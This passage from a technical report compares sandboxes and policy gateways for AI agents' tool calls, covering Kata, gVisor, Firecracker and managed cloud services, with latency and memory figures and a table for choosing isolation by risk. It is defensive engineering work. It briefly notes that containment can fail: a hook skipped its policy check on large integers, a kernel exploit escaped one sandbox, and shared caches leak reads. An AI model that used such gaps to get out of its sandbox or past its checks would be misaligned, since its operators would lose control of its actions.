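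Complete systems are slower because they also pass messages between programs and write records. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) put the same policy in four places on one laptop. The median delay was 39.5 milliseconds inside the agent's own process, 43.9 in a coding agent's hook (a program it runs before each tool call), 54.7 in an egress proxy and 91.8 in an MCP gateway. *CATP* (2026) reports about 85 milliseconds per call for Claude Code and Codex, including the time to save an audit record to disk. An operator with a slow gateway should therefore check its logging and connections before cutting rules.

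### How much time a task loses

Suppose a new Kata pod takes 1.9 seconds to start, and a warm pod takes 0.1 seconds to hand over (the second figure is an assumption). The share of total time spent waiting for the sandbox is the wait divided by the sum of the wait and the command's run time. For a half-second command in a new pod, that is 1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 0.5), or 79%.

| Work that follows the start | Length | Share spent waiting, new pod | Share spent waiting, warm pod |
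|---|---|---|---|
| Short command | 0.5 seconds | 79% | 17% |
| Model response | 5 seconds | 28% | 2% |
| Long test run | 5 minutes | 0.6% | 0.03% |

*ActPlane* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 10 seconds per turn, which includes the model's five seconds. With a warm pod, Shaw's MCP gateway would add about as much delay as the sandbox. But the Azure warm pool described earlier took a couple of seconds to hand over a pod, which would cancel the saving in this example. Operators should therefore time that step on their own cluster.

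Reusing a sandbox saves more time. If a task takes 220 seconds and consists of 40 short commands, each followed by a model response, starting a new pod for every command adds 76 seconds. Using one pod for the whole task adds 1.9 seconds, but anything a hostile command leaves behind can then affect later commands. DeepSeek keeps each sandbox for a whole task. Its virtual machines last a median of 15.5 minutes, so a two-second start is about 0.2% of that time.

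An operator could also start the sandbox while the model is still writing its response, which would hide the delay completely. *SpecBox* warns that it is hard to predict which tool an agent will call next. The prediction matters less if every shell command uses the same template.

Warm pods use memory while they wait. Unique AI's *Agent Sandboxes*, a vendor's planning guide, recommends a pool half the size of the expected number of simultaneous users, with 4 GiB per pod. For 100 users, that means 50 warm pods using 200 GiB of memory. At the guide's ratio of six pods per server, the operator would need 25 servers instead of 17. *Nanvix* (2026) similarly notes that using extra resources to start cloud functions faster can reduce how many workloads fit on a server.

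### Memory per sandbox

The consultancy SoftwareSeni puts Kata's memory overhead at 100 to 300 MiB per pod in *AI Agent Sandboxing Explained*, but the figure has no measurement behind it and is only a rough guide. The ordinary containers in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) used about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at their peak, and 512 of them ran on one server. If SoftwareSeni's range is right, moving those containers to Kata would take another 50 to 150 GiB in total. According to Cloud Native Now, Kata 4.0 includes the runtime's overhead in its resource accounting, which should help Kubernetes avoid overfilling a server.

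DeepSeek has run up to 3,200 containers or 800 Firecracker virtual machines on one server. Processor time was rarely the constraint because about 90% of sandboxes used at most 5% of what they had requested. Memory was harder to share because the host and each guest often cached the same image data, and guests did not return freed memory to the host.

Huang and colleagues cut peak memory use by 40% on servers with AMD EPYC 9655 processors and 1.5 TB of memory by mapping one cached copy of the image into every guest. This probably weakens security. Abudraham and colleagues used a shared cached file to detect a neighbour's reads, and CVE-2026-24834 stemmed from an optimisation that maps an image directly into guest memory. DeepSeek can accept more of this risk because all the sandboxes belong to one company. A second technique, which finds idle memory in each guest and returns it to the host,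 reduced memory use over the whole run by 21% without sharing anything.

### Code, file and network speed

Code can run faster or slower in a virtual machine, depending on what it does. In *ParaCell*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested Kata-style containers on a server with an AMD EPYC 9654 processor. A simple system call took 96 nanoseconds, compared with 404 under runc, because runc's calls went through extra protections against side-channel attacks at the host kernel. Programs that access scattered addresses across a large amount of memory ran up to 50% slower in the virtual machine, because the processor has to translate each address twice.

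File speed depends heavily on the setup. Shared directories are slower than a block device, according to both Kata's documentation and Edera. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on agents in healthcare, reports a gVisor overhead of 20% to 40% on sequential file reads and 2 to 5 milliseconds per new network connection. In *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), Kata had the lowest web server throughput of the runtimes tested at almost every file size. Low throughput matters much less for a shell tool without network access than for a public website.

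The effect on a whole task depends on the share of its time the agent spends running tools. Wu and colleagues use an earlier study's estimate of about 40%, while the share was about 2% for the tasks in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*. If tool calls took 20% longer, the first kind of task would take 8% longer and the second 0.4% longer.

### Hardware, kernels and rules

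Kata works best on a physical server. On a rented virtual machine it needs nested virtualisation, which can slow it down. Wu and colleagues cite one earlier study in which nesting more than doubled container start-up time, and another in which it cut the throughput of I/O-heavy programs by a factor of up to 4.3. In their own nested tests on agent tasks, Kata-style containers took about a third longer than their new runtime, ParaCell, when the host assigned memory in 4-kilobyte pages, but only 1% longer with 2-megabyte pages. The larger pages waste memory, however, and used 23% more on average in their coding runs with Claude Code.

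PVM runs a guest kernel without hardware virtualisation, so it avoids nested virtualisation. *A Sandbox Service Built on Kata and PVM* (Wang, 2026) describes a demonstration that combined PVM with Kata's Rust runtime on EKS. However, Wu and colleagues found that some memory-heavy programs ran up to 2.1 times slower under PVM than under runc.

Graphics cards make isolation harder. In KubeFM's *GPU Containers as a Service* (2026), the engineer Landon Clipp describes building a shared service with Kata and QEMU. Virtual machines with eight cards initially took more than 30 minutes to boot, but this later fell to a few minutes. He rejected gVisor because NVIDIA keeps changing its driver interface, so Google has to update gVisor for every driver release and supports only a handful of cards. It is usually simpler to give the shell tool no access to graphics cards and run work that needs them in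 a separate service.

Every Kata node also has two kernels to patch, the host's and the guest's, and they may be far apart in age. DeepSeek's test hosts ran Linux 7.0 and their guests ran Linux 6.1, so an administrator there would have to check each new kernel bug against both. Updating Kata changes the guest kernel only in new sandboxes, so warm pods and long-running workspaces keep the old one until someone restarts them.

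Operators have to update the rules whenever a tool or its options change, and test them at every point that enforces them. Shaw's four checkpoints gave matching results in 1,865 comparisons, but his tests found that the hook never queried the policy engine if an argument contained an integer of 2⁵³ or more. Under the system's default setting, the hook then didn't stop the call. The policy itself was correct, so testing only the policy engine would have missed the fault.

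### Managed services

Microsoft's AKS offers Kata pods with Cloud Hypervisor as the virtual machine monitor, according to Kata Containers. Google's GKE offers gVisor instead. According to Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, each pod can request gVisor on Autopilot, where Google manages the servers. On Standard, an administrator turns gVisor on for particular nodes, and every pod on those nodes runs in it.

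Amazon's support for Kata lagged until recently. In February 2026, The Stack reported that running Kata on EKS meant renting whole physical servers. AWS also published an Agent Sandbox blueprint for EKS, but that uses gVisor, and the customer has to install it.

AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes for EKS in November 2026, so accounts from October 2026 that say EKS has no managed option are out of date. One runtimeClassName setting puts a pod in its own Firecracker virtual machine, according to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026). Vaughan-Nichols (2026) explains in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM* that this virtual machine runs beside the customer's rented server and uses some of that server's processors and memory, so the virtual machines aren't nested. A confidential mode also protects the pod from the host's administrators.

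The service has no extra charge, but it doesn't support graphics cards and allows at most five sandboxes per virtual processor. On servers whose processors run two threads per core, customers get only half the compute, so a job that keeps the processor busy could cost twice as much. This probably wouldn't affect most agent sandboxes if they are as idle as DeepSeek's. The limit of five is also fairly generous, since DeepSeek's 800 virtual machines per server come to about four per core.

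All three services provide only the sandbox. The operator still needs a gateway and network rules.

### Choosing a sandbox

The choice depends on what the tool can run, who else uses the machine, and which secrets an attacker could reach by escaping the sandbox. If an operator's answers fall in different rows of this table, the lower row is the safer choice.

| Tool risk | Tenants on the machine | Secrets an escape could expose | Sandbox | Where the gateway is needed |
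|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tools or trusted code | One | None of value | Process-level sandbox | In a separate process that the agent cannot change |
| Generated code with ordinary software needs | Several teams in one company | A few short-lived credentials | gVisor | In another pod |
| Shell commands, package installation or tests from untrusted projects | Several customers | Other customers' data or the cluster's credentials | Kata | In another pod, preferably on another node |
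| Code that is likely to attack its sandbox | One customer per machine | Anything the operator cannot afford to lose | Separate machine | On another machine, as the only route to other tools |

Every row needs a gateway because a call that deletes a remote database works equally well from any sandbox.

A process-level sandbox restricts a program with the host kernel's own features and adds the least overhead. In *Sandlock* (2026), a database ran at close to full speed in such a sandbox, but at about 76% of full speed in Docker. Ghosh mentions another example, Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, which also filters a local agent's connections by domain. The weakness is the shared kernel, which is how Copy Fail got past OpenShell in Red Hat's test. A developer's laptop usually needs something stronger because of the access keys on it, even though it may look like a one-tenant machine that belongs in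 the first row.

gVisor starts in about a third of Kata's time and runs on almost any rented server. Agent Sandbox suggests it for operators without hardware virtualisation. They should first test it with the packages their agents install, since some may not work.

Kata suits unreviewed code running on a server that several customers share, and Agent Sandbox recommends it for that case. DeepSeek similarly uses individual Firecracker virtual machines for security tasks and ordinary containers for most software engineering. But it runs those containers inside larger virtual machines, so code that escapes from a container still has another boundary to cross.

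A separate machine makes sense when even a rare escape would do too much damage. Trickest's *Why We Built a Slower Sandbox* describes a service that gives each sandbox its own rented server, so an attacker who takes over the operating system finds no other customer's sandbox there. Rented servers can still share physical hardware, in which case only the cloud provider's hypervisor separates them. An operator who doesn't want to rely on the hypervisor has to rent or buy a whole physical server and pay for it even when it is idle.
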